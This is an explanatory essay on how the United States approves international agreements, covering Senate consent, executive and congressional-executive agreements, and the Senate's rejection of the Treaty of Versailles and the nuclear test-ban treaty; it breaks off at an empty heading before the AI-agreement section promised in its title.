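# How the United States approves international agreements: Senate consent, its alternatives and the prospects for an AI agreement

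## How the United States enters international agreements

In US law, a treaty is an international agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present have consented to it, as Article II, section 2 of the Constitution requires. The House of Representatives has no vote. Treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Presidents concluded the rest under a statute, under an earlier treaty or on their own authority. They also make promises to foreign governments that are not legally binding.

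International lawyers use the word "treaty" more broadly. *International Agreements and U.S. Law* (Kirgis, 1997) explains that they call any agreement between states a treaty if the parties intend it to have legal effect internationally. An agreement that a president signs without asking Congress may therefore be a treaty under international law but an "executive agreement" under U.S. law, and the other government can hold the United States to it either way.

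### From signature to ratification

The executive branch negotiates treaties. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate chamber to ask for advice on a treaty before it was signed, but the senators sent the matter to a committee and he never went back. Later presidents have also stayed away, as the law professor Michael Ramsey recounts in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*. They or their envoys sign a text, which is only a preliminary commitment, and then ask for the Senate's consent, often having consulted some senators informally during the negotiations.

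The president then sends the signed text to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the Senate's procedure. An old rule keeps every treaty secret until the senators vote to lift the secrecy, which they normally do by unanimous consent when they refer the treaty to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report the treaty back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can take no action, which requires no vote.

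After the committee reports a treaty, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the floor, where it must normally stay for a day. The majority leader then asks for unanimous consent to take up the treaty, or moves to do so. If the leader makes that motion during an ordinary legislative session, senators cannot debate the motion.

On the floor, senators may first amend the text of the treaty. They then consider the resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate gives its consent and to which senators can attach conditions. Often they agree to skip the text and go straight to the resolution. Opponents can prolong the debate until the Senate votes for cloture, which normally takes 60 senators and ends debate after at most thirty more hours. The final vote requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, consent takes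 67, so a treaty with enough support to pass also has enough for cloture. When many senators are absent, cloture can take more votes than consent, which needs only 54 if 80 senators vote.

The Senate's vote permits the president to ratify a treaty, though newspapers often wrongly report that the Senate itself has ratified it. The president ratifies by exchanging formal documents with the other government or, for a treaty among many states, by depositing one with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The president may also decide not to ratify.

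The conditions matter as much as the vote. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, gives the usual meanings of the labels, which senators have not used consistently:

- A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty, with or without a change to its text, and the other party has to accept it.
- An understanding sets out how the United States interprets a provision, without altering it.
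- A declaration states the Senate's position on a matter of policy that the treaty raises.
- A condition, or proviso, usually imposes a procedure on the president. When senators approved the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO, for example, they required the president to certify certain things to them.

A president who will not accept these terms cannot ratify the treaty. If senators rewrite the text, the other parties have to agree to the new wording. The Senate did something close to this in 1795 with the Jay Treaty, a settlement with Britain. It insisted on suspending an article that let Britain restrict American trade in the British West Indies, and Britain ratified without objecting.

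The Senate can add amendments and reservations by a simple majority, but the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. Fifty-one senators can therefore attach a reservation that drives away some of the treaty's supporters, or that the president or the foreign government will refuse.

Some treaties do not come to a vote. Unlike a bill, which expires at the end of each two-year Congress, a treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or agree to return it to the president. When a new Congress begins, a treaty that the committee had already reported goes back to the committee, which must report it again before the Senate can take it up. Opponents who want to end consideration of a treaty by postponing it indefinitely also need a two-thirds vote. A maritime boundary agreement with Cuba has been before the Senate since 1978, and the executive branch has applied it provisionally through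 a series of two-year executive agreements, as Mulligan notes.

### Why the framers chose two-thirds

Before the Constitution, the states governed their common affairs through a single Congress under the Articles of Confederation. Each state had one vote, and nine of the thirteen had to agree to a treaty. The southern states came to value that threshold during a dispute with Spain in the 1780s.

In June 1784 Spain closed the Mississippi to American traffic. The settlers moving into the West came mostly from the South, and without the river they could not readily get their goods to the sea. The next spring a Spanish envoy, Don Diego de Gardoqui, arrived to negotiate a commercial treaty, with instructions not to give way on navigation. Congress told John Jay, its Secretary for Foreign Affairs, to insist on access to the river. The talks stalled, and on 3 August 1786 Jay asked Congress to forgo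 use of the river for twenty-five or thirty years in return for a commercial treaty. The deal would have largely benefited northern shipping and fisheries and harmed the South and West. On 29 August seven northern states voted to release Jay from his instructions and five southern states voted against, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The United States, Spain, and the Navigation of the Mississippi River* (2024). Seven votes were enough to change his instructions, but a treaty needed nine. In late April 1787, weeks before the Constitutional Convention met, James Madison wrote that the project was at an end.

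The Convention's records do not show who first proposed the Senate's two-thirds requirement. In an essay for the Heritage Foundation, Ramsey presumes that the delegates carried it over from the nine-of-thirteen rule, which seems right. A draft of 6 August 1787 gave the Senate alone the power to make treaties. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* explains that delegates from the small states liked this arrangement because each state had an equal say in the Senate. Madison wanted the president involved, and in September a committee of eleven delegates had the president and Senate share the power and added the supermajority. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed giving the House a role as well, but lost by ten states to one.

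The votes of 8 September, recorded in Madison's notes (Teaching American History, *Saturday, September 8*), are better evidence of the sectional motive than most of the speeches. Wilson argued that people who could not trust a majority were not fit to be one society, but his motion to drop the two-thirds rule won only Delaware. A stricter rule, requiring two-thirds of all senators instead of those present, won only the Carolinas and Georgia. Madison then proposed a quorum of two-thirds of the members, which would have made it harder to approve a treaty while southern senators were away. His motion failed by one vote, with support from Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia, the same five states that had voted against Jay the year before.

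The rule also had Northern support. The clause passed by eight states to three, with New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut in favour and Georgia against. New England had its own interest at risk in the Atlantic fisheries, and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania named the fisheries and the Mississippi together as "the two great objects of the Union". Hugh Williamson of North Carolina, who owned a good deal of western land, wrote that the rule was there for the "express purpose" of stopping a majority from giving up the Mississippi.

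Critics in the southern states thought even this too weak. At Virginia's ratifying convention, James Monroe objected that the clause counted only the senators present. With thirteen states and twenty-six senators, fourteen made a quorum, and ten of those could have approved a treaty.

Beach (2021), in *The Good of Each of the Parts*, treats the choice of voting threshold as a collective action problem. If every state must agree, a single state can hold out for concessions and little gets done. If a bare majority is enough, that majority can keep a treaty's benefits and leave the costs to everyone else. The two-thirds rule was a compromise that leaned towards protecting the minority. Beach argues that it now makes treaties too hard to conclude, because the regional rivalry behind it has faded. Ramsey gives a reason for the rule that does not depend on that rivalry. Congress can repeal an unwise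 statute, but an unwise treaty remains a binding promise to another country. This reason carries less weight than it once did, because modern presidents claim the power to withdraw from treaties whose terms allow it.

### The arithmetic of a blocking minority

When all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. The Senate approved an early treaty, the Jay Treaty, by 20 votes to 10, exactly the minimum required, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

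Each state elects two senators whatever its size, so seventeen states are enough to supply the 34. The seventeen with the fewest people run from Wyoming, with 588,753, up to Kansas, with 2,977,220. On the Census Bureau's estimates for 1 July 2025 they have 25,158,105 inhabitants between them, out of 341,784,857 in the whole country:

25,158,105 ÷ 341,784,857 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 per cent.

When the framers wrote the Constitution, the smallest share of the public whose senators could stop a treaty was about 14 per cent, a figure Beach takes from the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin. That share has since roughly halved.

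That is a lower limit, and no such bloc exists. The seventeen states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho, whose senators agree on little. Thirty-four senators from the seventeen most populous states would represent about 70 per cent of the country. Party is usually a better guide than population. Any party with 34 senators who vote together can refuse consent, so a president whose party has fewer than 67 seats needs votes from outside it. In 1787 Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts had the opposite worry, that senators representing less than a fifth of the people might make a treaty.

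### Five forms of commitment

A president who cannot find 67 votes, or would prefer not to look for them, has other ways to make a commitment.

A **congressional-executive agreement** is a binding agreement that Congress authorises by ordinary legislation, passed by both houses. The practice dates from 1792, when Congress let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign postmasters for exchanging mail. Congress usually gives its permission in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, authorises data-sharing agreements with countries that meet requirements on privacy and civil liberties. More rarely, Congress approves a finished text, as it did in 2020 with the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Other laws require the president to submit a proposed agreement and wait, either until Congress approves it or for a fixed period in which Congress may pass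 a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) calls these "report-and-wait" laws, and they often include fast-track procedures for the vote.

An **agreement made under an earlier treaty** draws its authority from that treaty, which the Senate has already approved. A 1903 treaty authorised the executive agreement by which the United States acquired its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Treaties with Mexico set up a boundary and water commission whose decisions the executive branch can accept one at a time. Senators have sometimes complained that an agreement went beyond the treaty it relied on.

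A **sole executive agreement** is binding too, but it rests only on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments. John Adams settled a claim against the Netherlands this way in 1799, and the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took the same form. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020), the president may promise only what presidential authority is enough to carry out. If Congress objects and the president's power over the subject is doubtful, nobody knows whether the courts would give the agreement effect.

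A **political commitment** is not binding under international law, though breaking one can seriously damage a government's reputation. The best-known example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which thirty-five states made commitments on borders, human rights and economic cooperation. Under its rules, the State Department generally presumes that an international agreement is binding unless its text or history shows otherwise, so negotiators who want a non-binding one do well to say so in the text. Since 2023 the executive branch has had to report the more significant political commitments to Congress, as it already did with binding executive agreements.

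| Form | Who must approve | Binds in international law? | Effect in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Self-executing provisions, which courts can apply directly, rank with federal statutes, above state law and below the Constitution; other provisions need implementing legislation |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress, by legislation before or after negotiation | Yes | Depends on the agreement's terms and the legislation behind it; the statute itself is ordinary federal law |
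| Agreement under an earlier treaty | The president, within the authority that the earlier treaty gives | Yes | Depends on the earlier treaty and on whether the new terms are self-executing |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | The Supreme Court has upheld some, chiefly settlements of claims; beyond that the effect is uncertain |
| Political commitment | The president alone, on the executive branch's view | No | None; existing law still controls |

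The four binding forms have equal status in international law, and international lawyers call all of them treaties.

Some agreements do not fit the categories in the table. The Obama administration defended its power to join the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a pact on intellectual property, partly by citing statutes that let it carry out the terms, though none of them expressly authorised a new agreement. Some scholars accept this reasoning where the president already has the domestic powers needed and Congress has not objected. Critics reply that the power to carry out a policy domestically does not include the power to commit the country to it internationally.

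In practice, the executive branch chooses the form of an agreement. The State Department's Circular 175 procedure lists eight factors to weigh, including how far the agreement commits the whole nation or exposes it to risk, whether it would affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation, what the United States has done in similar cases and what Congress prefers. No factor is decisive, so officials have wide discretion.

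Scholars have long disagreed about whether the Constitution limits that choice. Ramsey points out that Article I forbids the states to make treaties but lets them enter into an "Agreement or Compact" with the consent of Congress. The framers evidently recognised lesser agreements, and Ramsey thinks a president may make these alone. He argues that important agreements must go to the Senate, because otherwise the protection for the minority would be worthless. Other scholars, including Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, argue that practice since the Second World War has made approval by both houses of Congress a complete alternative to Senate consent. The courts have not settled the matter, mostly because they dismiss such cases without deciding the question.

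By rough custom, trade agreements go through both houses of Congress, while agreements on mutual defence, extradition, human rights, taxation and arms control have mostly gone to the Senate as treaties. To defend its role, the Senate declared when consenting to several arms control treaties that any agreement to limit American forces "in a militarily significant manner" must come to it as a treaty under Article II.

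## The Treaty of Versailles: rejected in 1919 and 1920

Germany and the Allies signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, after the First World War. Its first part was the Covenant of the League of Nations, the charter of a new organisation that President Woodrow Wilson hoped would prevent future wars. The Senate refused its consent three times on 19 November 1919 and once more on 19 March 1920. In the last vote, a majority of senators voted in favour, but not the two-thirds needed for consent.

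### What the League would have required

The League was to have an Assembly, in which each member had one vote, and a smaller Council led by the main Allied powers. The U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* contains the obligations that worried senators. Under Article X, members promised to respect each other's territory and independence and to preserve them against external aggression. If a member faced attack, the Council would "advise" on how to keep that promise. Under Article XVI, if a member went to war in breach of the Covenant's rules for settling disputes, the others had to cut off trade and finance with it at once. The Council would recommend what forces each should contribute. A member could leave after two years' notice if it had met its obligations.

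It was unclear whether any of this could make the United States fight. The Council could only advise and recommend, and its decisions generally needed the agreement of every member present, including the American delegate. Only Congress can declare war. Wilson still thought the promise was serious. In a letter of 8 March 1920, which a newspaper reported under the headline *Wilson Firm for Unaltered Pact*, he wrote that there was no escaping the moral obligation in Article X.

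### The factions and Lodge's reservations

Republicans held 49 of the 96 seats in the Senate and Democrats 47. On the treaty, senators fell into four groups, whose sizes are approximate because some senators moved between them:

- About forty Democrats were loyal to Wilson and wanted the treaty as it stood, or with reservations that changed little. Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska led them.
- About a dozen Republicans, the "mild reservationists", wanted to join the League with modest reservations.
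- Some twenty other Republicans, the "strong reservationists", would join only on terms that released the United States from most firm duties. Their leader was Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, who was both majority leader and chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations.
- Between 12 and 18 "irreconcilables" opposed the League on any terms. Most were Republicans, such as William Borah of Idaho, but a few were Democrats, such as James Reed of Missouri.

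If every senator voted, consent required 64 votes. The loyal Democrats and the mild reservationists together had fewer than 60, and the Republicans who would accept the League on some terms had fewer than 40, so neither Wilson nor Lodge could reach 64 without the other's followers.

Lodge first tried to change the treaty itself. On 4 November 1919 he proposed deleting three articles that gave Japan Germany's rights in the Chinese province of Shantung, but lost by 26 votes to 41 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 63*, 1919). The Senate then adopted fourteen reservations, which *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) reproduces in full. In January 1920 five Democrats and four Republicans met informally to look for a compromise. The last column of the table shows the results of those talks, taken from *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace With Germany* (Lodge and Hitchcock,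 1920).

| No. | What the reservation provided | Result of the January talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States alone judges whether it has met its obligations before leaving; Congress can give notice without the president | No decision |
| 2 | No obligation under Article X, and no use of American forces under the treaty, unless Congress agrees in the particular case | Deadlock |
| 3 | No mandate (a territory to govern on the League's behalf) without action by Congress | Accepted unchanged |
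| 4 | The United States alone decides which questions are domestic, including immigration and tariffs | Minor rewording |
| 5 | The Monroe Doctrine, the US policy against European interference in the Americas, is outside the League's reach and for the United States alone to interpret | Deadlock |
| 6 | No assent to the Shantung articles | Agreed to omit the names of China and Japan |
| 7 | Congress must provide by law for American representatives | Rewording, much the same in effect |
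| 8 | The Reparation Commission may interfere with US–German trade only if Congress approves | Accepted unchanged |
| 9 | No contribution to League expenses unless Congress appropriates the money | No decision |
| 10 | The United States may exceed agreed arms limits if at war or under threat of invasion | New text: no arms plan binds until Congress accepts it |
| 11 | Citizens of a state under League sanctions may keep dealing with Americans if the United States permits | No decision |
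| 12 | Nothing in the treaty approves illegal acts against the rights of American citizens | Accepted unchanged |
| 13 | No part in the international labour organisation until Congress provides for it | Accepted unchanged |
| 14 | The United States is not bound by decisions in which a member and its dominions cast more than one vote | No decision |

Half of the fourteen reservations left a decision to Congress. The last was aimed at the British Empire, whose dominions had their own seats in the League's Assembly.

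Borah thought that no reservation could help. In the debate printed with Lodge's text, he pointed out that the senators had not changed Article XI, which made any war or threat of war the League's concern. He argued that once an American delegate had voted for military action, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare to use it. Like Wilson, he believed that League membership carried a moral obligation, and he opposed joining for that reason.

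### The votes

On 17 November 1919 Hitchcock went to the White House to ask whether Wilson would accept Lodge's terms. Wilson told him that if the Senate consented with those reservations, he would "pocket" the treaty, meaning he would not ratify it, according to *1919 The United States IV* (2020), an episode of the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century. The next day Wilson wrote to Hitchcock that Lodge's resolution amounted to "nullification" and that he hoped the treaty's supporters would vote against it. He expected its defeat to open the way for a "genuine resolution of ratification".

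The Senate rejected Lodge's resolution on 19 November by 55 votes to 39, with 42 Democrats and 13 irreconcilable Republicans against it. Democrats spent several hours trying to win over the mild reservationists, and then the Senate rejected the resolution again, by 51 to 41. Oscar Underwood of Alabama moved to consent without reservations, but his motion failed by 38 to 53, with the mild reservationists voting against it. Porter McCumber of North Dakota was the only Republican to support the motion, according to a newspaper report of the session, *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*.

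The Senate took the treaty up again in February 1920, after the bipartisan talks had failed. Senators adopted most of the changes the nine negotiators had discussed, made the reservation on Article X somewhat stricter and added a fifteenth reservation expressing sympathy for Irish self-government. In the final roll-call vote on 19 March, 49 senators voted for the resolution and 35 against (Congressional Record, 1920). Consent required two-thirds of the 84 votes cast, or 56, so the resolution fell seven votes short.

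Twenty-eight Republicans and 21 Democrats voted in favour, and 12 Republicans and 23 Democrats voted against. All the Republican opponents and a few of the Democratic ones were irreconcilables, but most of the 23 Democrats wanted to join the League and were following Wilson. If seven of them had changed sides, the resolution would have passed by 56 to 28. Absences did not decide the result, because absent senators had mostly arranged pairs in which two supporters stayed away for each opponent who did.

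That night the Senate voted 47 to 37 to send the treaty back to Wilson. Irvine Lenroot, a Wisconsin Republican, said that the Senate could not approve it with these reservations until the president let the Democrats vote for them. He said Wilson could resubmit the treaty whenever he was ready, but Wilson never did.

### Why the treaty failed

The defeat later became an argument for letting majorities of both houses approve treaties. But in November 1919 no version of the treaty won half the votes. In March 1920 a simple majority would have been enough for consent, but Wilson would probably still have refused to ratify. Hitchcock, his leader in the Senate, called it "improbable" that he would accept the resolution. A lower threshold would not have removed the reservations, since the Senate adopted those by simple majority. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261* (1920) records that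 the reservation on Article X passed by 54 to 26. A simple-majority rule might have changed the bargaining, because the loyal Democrats and the mild reservationists together made a majority, but in practice the mild reservationists stayed with Lodge.

Wilson's refusal to compromise explains more of the treaty's defeat. According to a history textbook, Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*, Democratic senators told him that Lodge's terms left the essentials intact, and he replied that the terms cut the heart out of the treaty. In his *Letter Read at the Jackson Day Dinner* in January 1920, he blamed the Senate and proposed putting the question to voters at that year's election. In his letter of 8 March, he did not specify which reservations he could accept. The historian Thomas Bailey, in *Woodrow Wilson and the Great Betrayal* (1945), held him chiefly responsible, and the March vote count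 supports that judgment.

Other historians put more weight on Wilson's health. He broke off a speaking tour on 26 September 1919 and had a severe stroke a few days later. John Milton Cooper, in *Breaking the Heart of the World* (2001), thinks that a healthy Wilson might well have compromised. Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* likewise attributes the defeat to the loss of his leadership. But the stroke cannot have caused his position, because he had rejected Lodge's terms before the tour began, according to the Macmillan textbook. By 17 November Hitchcock found him looking much better but no more willing to give way. Illness may well have hardened his position and cut him off from advice, but nobody can test what he would have done without it.

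Partisanship made approval harder. Wilson had taken no senators to the peace talks, and the Republicans had won the Senate in 1918. Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, a Democrat, complained that almost every line of the reservations implied hostility to the president. But both parties split in the March vote, and they agreed on some terms, such as the reservation on mandates, which passed 68 to 4, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 198* (1920).

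The January talks are the best evidence that Article X was a real disagreement rather than a pretext. The nine senators settled eight of the fourteen reservations, at least tentatively, and made some progress on others. On the last day the Democrats offered a compromise on Article X drafted by former president William Howard Taft, a Republican. Lodge rejected it and said he could not consent to any change. Hitchcock told reporters that he and his colleagues were acting independently of the White House, so Wilson's orders cannot explain why the talks failed.

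Lodge was therefore as unwilling as Wilson to compromise on the central point. In March, however, 21 Democrats decided they could accept Lodge's wording, but Wilson's instructions kept enough of the others from joining them to defeat the treaty. Wilson was the immediate cause, but he was resisting a change that Lodge, too, considered essential.

### Would the Allies have accepted the reservations?

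In November Lodge's resolution required at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan to accept the reservations in writing. Robinson objected that Japan would certainly refuse the one on Shantung, and that Britain and France probably would too. In March the Senate instead required every signatory to accept the reservations, but treated silence as acceptance if a government did not object before the United States deposited its ratification. Lodge defended this as normal practice, since a reservation usually keeps some power for the government making it and asks nothing of the others. George Norris, a Nebraska Republican, worried that a government might not have time to object.

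The reservations that only settled which branch of the US government would decide a matter, such as appointments or expenses, would probably have passed without objection. The reservation on Article X weakened a guarantee that mattered greatly to France, but the alternative was a League without the United States. Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary who had just been on a mission to Washington, argued in *The Times* at the end of January 1920 that it would be a mistake to refuse American cooperation because it came with conditions.

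The Shantung reservation was harder for the Allies to accept, even without the names of China and Japan. The March version of the fourteenth reservation was also harder, because it demanded as many votes for the United States as for Britain and its dominions together. Britain also had reason to dislike the new reservation on Ireland. The Allies could have stayed silent more easily than they could have accepted the reservations in writing, but even their silence was not certain. When the Senate consented in 1926 to joining the Permanent Court of International Justice, it attached five reservations, and the court's members found some of them unacceptable. A later attempt to join won 52 votes to 36 in January 1935, again seven short of two-thirds, according to U.S. State Department notes.

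### How the war ended instead

The United States was still formally at war with Germany. On the night of the March defeat, Philander Knox, an irreconcilable from Pennsylvania, moved to take up a joint resolution repealing the declaration of war. A joint resolution needs only simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature. Congress passed one that spring, but Wilson vetoed it.

Warren Harding, a Republican senator who had backed Lodge's terms, won the presidential election in November 1920. Knox introduced a new resolution in April 1921. The House passed the final text by 263 votes to 59 and the Senate by 38 to 19, and Harding signed it on 2 July 1921.

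Congress could end the war in American law by itself, but it could not create obligations for Germany. So Harding negotiated a separate treaty, which the two governments signed in Berlin on 25 August 1921. The new treaty gave the United States the rights it would have had under the Treaty of Versailles but excluded the Covenant. The Senate consented on 18 October, on condition that no American would take part in any body under the treaty unless Congress had provided for it by law. Lodge's seventh reservation had contained much the same condition. The treaty came into force on 11 November 1921, exactly three years after the armistice, and the United States never joined the League.

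## The nuclear test ban treaty: rejected in 1999

Nearly eighty years after rejecting the Treaty of Versailles, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small and wherever they take place. Earlier treaties had restricted tests to underground explosions no more powerful than 150,000 tons of TNT, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2005). President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the new treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. On 13 October 1999, senators voted 51 to 48 against consent, so the treaty fell short of even the simple majority that Lodge's resolution had won in March 1920.

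### Two years in committee and a sudden vote

Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, would not hold a hearing on the treaty. He wanted his committee to vote first on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and on amendments to a treaty limiting missile defences, neither of which Clinton had sent to the Senate. The majority leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi, fully backed Helms, and Kimball (1998) criticised this in *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate*.

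In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking Helms for hearings and a vote. He refused. On 8 September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until Lott scheduled a debate.

The Democrats did not know how many votes they had lost. Since the spring, two Republicans, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Paul Coverdell of Georgia, had been quietly asking their colleagues how they would vote, giving them briefing books and introducing them to expert critics of the treaty. They found about 30 opponents by June and 34, enough to block consent, by early September. Lott and Helms wanted at least 40 before risking a vote, because they expected some senators to give way under pressure from the White House. Kyl and Coverdell had 44 firm commitments by the end of September, according to *The Right Thing for Our Country*, by the journalist Matthew Rees in the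 Washington Examiner. His account draws mainly on Republican senators and their staff. Another count was 42, which would still have left the treaty with at most 58 votes.

On 29 September Joseph Biden of Delaware told Helms that he would use a spending bill to press for hearings and a vote. Lott offered a prompt vote after ten hours of debate. The Democrats bargained for more time, and on 1 October the Senate adopted a unanimous consent agreement, which it can adopt or change only if no senator objects. Under the terms printed in the Congressional Record (1999), the treaty would leave Helms's committee on 6 October, and debate would begin two days later. Senators would have 14 hours to debate the treaty and four more for each amendment. Each party's leader could offer one amendment, and nobody could propose any other reservation, understanding or condition.

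Tom Daschle of South Dakota, the Democratic leader, called this procedure unfair and even dangerous, but did not object. The Democrats had demanded a vote for months and could hardly refuse one. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, they also feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until mid-2001 or later, and thought continued inaction might do as much harm as defeat. Although the agreement left almost no room for revisions, Daschle told Rees that he had expected to find open-minded Republicans who would help work them out.

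Senate committees then held three days of hearings, only one of them by the Foreign Relations Committee. Daschle pointed out that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

### Could inspectors detect a small or hidden test?

Instruments can detect seismic waves from a large underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a very small explosion may look like an earthquake or a mine blast. A government can also muffle a test by setting off the device inside a large cavity, a technique known as decoupling.

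Opponents of the treaty pointed out that the Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting small tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, warned senators that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it gave up all tests while others carried out tests just too small to detect.

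Supporters conceded that some small tests might escape notice. William Cohen, the defence secretary, and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that such tests would not be militarily significant. Clinton argued that the treaty would make cheating easier to catch because it provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world and inspections at suspicious sites. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and already had to watch for foreign tests without those inspections.

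The two sides therefore applied different standards, with opponents asking whether the United States could verify a total ban and supporters asking whether anyone could gain much by cheating.

Later technical reviews mostly favoured the supporters. In 2002 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the completed network could detect and identify explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, if the tester did not try to hide them. It thought that a tester who did try could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two thousand tons. A second Academy committee reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved substantially. Neither committee thought that the network could detect every test, so the opponents were right that the United States could not fully verify a ban that covered even the smallest tests.

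### Could warheads stay reliable without tests?

Warheads contain plutonium, explosives and other materials that change with age. Without test explosions, the laboratories would have to find faults through the "stockpile stewardship" programme, which uses computer simulations, laser experiments and tests of components. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year at the time.

James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary and the critics' most persuasive witness, testified that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline. He said the programme would not be fully working for another ten years, and he objected that the ban was permanent. Lott later said that Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone else. Five other former defence secretaries joined Schlesinger in signing a letter against the treaty, while 32 Nobel laureates in physics endorsed it.

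The directors of the three weapons laboratories gave evidence that both sides could use. On 7 October they told senators that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that they could not guarantee success. When Carl Levin of Michigan pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted Clinton's safeguards. The next day they wrote that they were confident a well-supported programme could maintain the deterrent without testing. The Arms Control Association, which campaigned for the treaty, reports both their doubts and their support in *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

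Both Academy committees later largely agreed with the directors that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without test explosions if it funded the work and kept the skilled staff. This counts against Schlesinger's prediction of inevitable decline. His objection to permanence was harder to answer with technical evidence, because no review could establish what weapons the country might need decades later. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Clinton asked to study the treaty after the vote, tried to address that objection in January 2001. He recommended that the Senate and the executive branch review the treaty together every ten years, with the option to withdraw if they lost confidence in it.

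### Clinton's safeguards

Clinton had announced six safeguards in August 1995, as conditions for joining a test ban:

- A stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments.
- Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
- The ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the United States.
- Research to improve the monitoring of other countries.
- Better intelligence on foreign nuclear weapons.
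- A readiness to withdraw, after consulting Congress, if the defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify a critical type of warhead.

Daschle used his one amendment to add all six safeguards to the resolution of ratification, but they did not win over the opponents. Most promised money and effort that future Congresses would have to supply. The last relied on the treaty's existing right to withdraw for "supreme national interests," which a president would have to be willing to use. None allowed small tests or set an end date for the treaty.

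The safeguards were also four years old, so no senator could claim to have won them in return for a vote. In 1997 the administration had gained consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention by negotiating a long list of conditions with Republicans, but the agreement of 1 October 1999 ruled that out for the test ban, and most opponents had already committed themselves. Clinton said on 8 October that there was not enough time to work out the safeguards needed to win the votes, according to International Information Programs' *Clinton Asks Senate To Delay Vote On Nuclear Test Ban* (1999).

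### Why 62 senators could not get a delay

By 5 October Daschle and Lott were discussing a postponement. Two days later Richard Lugar of Indiana, the administration's most dependable Republican ally on foreign policy, came out against the treaty, and the White House gave up hope of winning. Lott said he would postpone the vote if Clinton both asked him to and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise.

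Sixty-two senators, 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats, asked their leaders on 12 October to put off the treaty until the next Congress, which would meet in 2001. Warner, Lugar and colleagues (1999) acknowledged in *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay* that the signatories disagreed about the treaty itself. Twenty of the 24 Republicans, who opposed the treaty but had wanted to keep the United States from publicly rejecting it, voted against it the next day.

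Daschle offered to leave the treaty alone until 2001 unless there were "extraordinary circumstances", such as new nuclear tests in South Asia. Lott tentatively accepted. But changing the agreement of 1 October required the consent of every senator, and a small group including Kyl, Helms and James Inhofe of Oklahoma would not give it. Kyl had also been circulating a legal argument from Douglas Feith, a Washington lawyer and former Pentagon official. Feith argued that a delay would keep the United States under a test ban the Senate had never approved, because a government that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

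The Senate could get around the objectors only by voting not to return to the treaty. It had interrupted the treaty debate to deal with an agriculture bill, and it needed a majority vote to resume. If five Republicans had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion to return would have failed and the treaty would have stayed on the calendar. Lott made the motion on 13 October, and the Congressional Record (1999) shows that it passed by 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The majority included all 24 Republicans who had signed the letter, even the four who supported the treaty. None of them was willing to challenge Lott's control of the Senate's schedule by voting against the motion.

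The Senate held the final vote later that day. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for the treaty, and Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a Democrat, answered "present". Clinton blamed partisanship, while Lott insisted that the treaty had failed on its merits. Party discipline explains why the vote went ahead when most senators wanted to postpone it, but not why 40 or more senators had already committed to Kyl and Coverdell to oppose the treaty, many of them after weeks of briefings on verification and reliability. A postponement would have spared the United States a public rejection, but many of those senators would still have had to change their minds for the treaty to be approved.

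### Signed but not ratified

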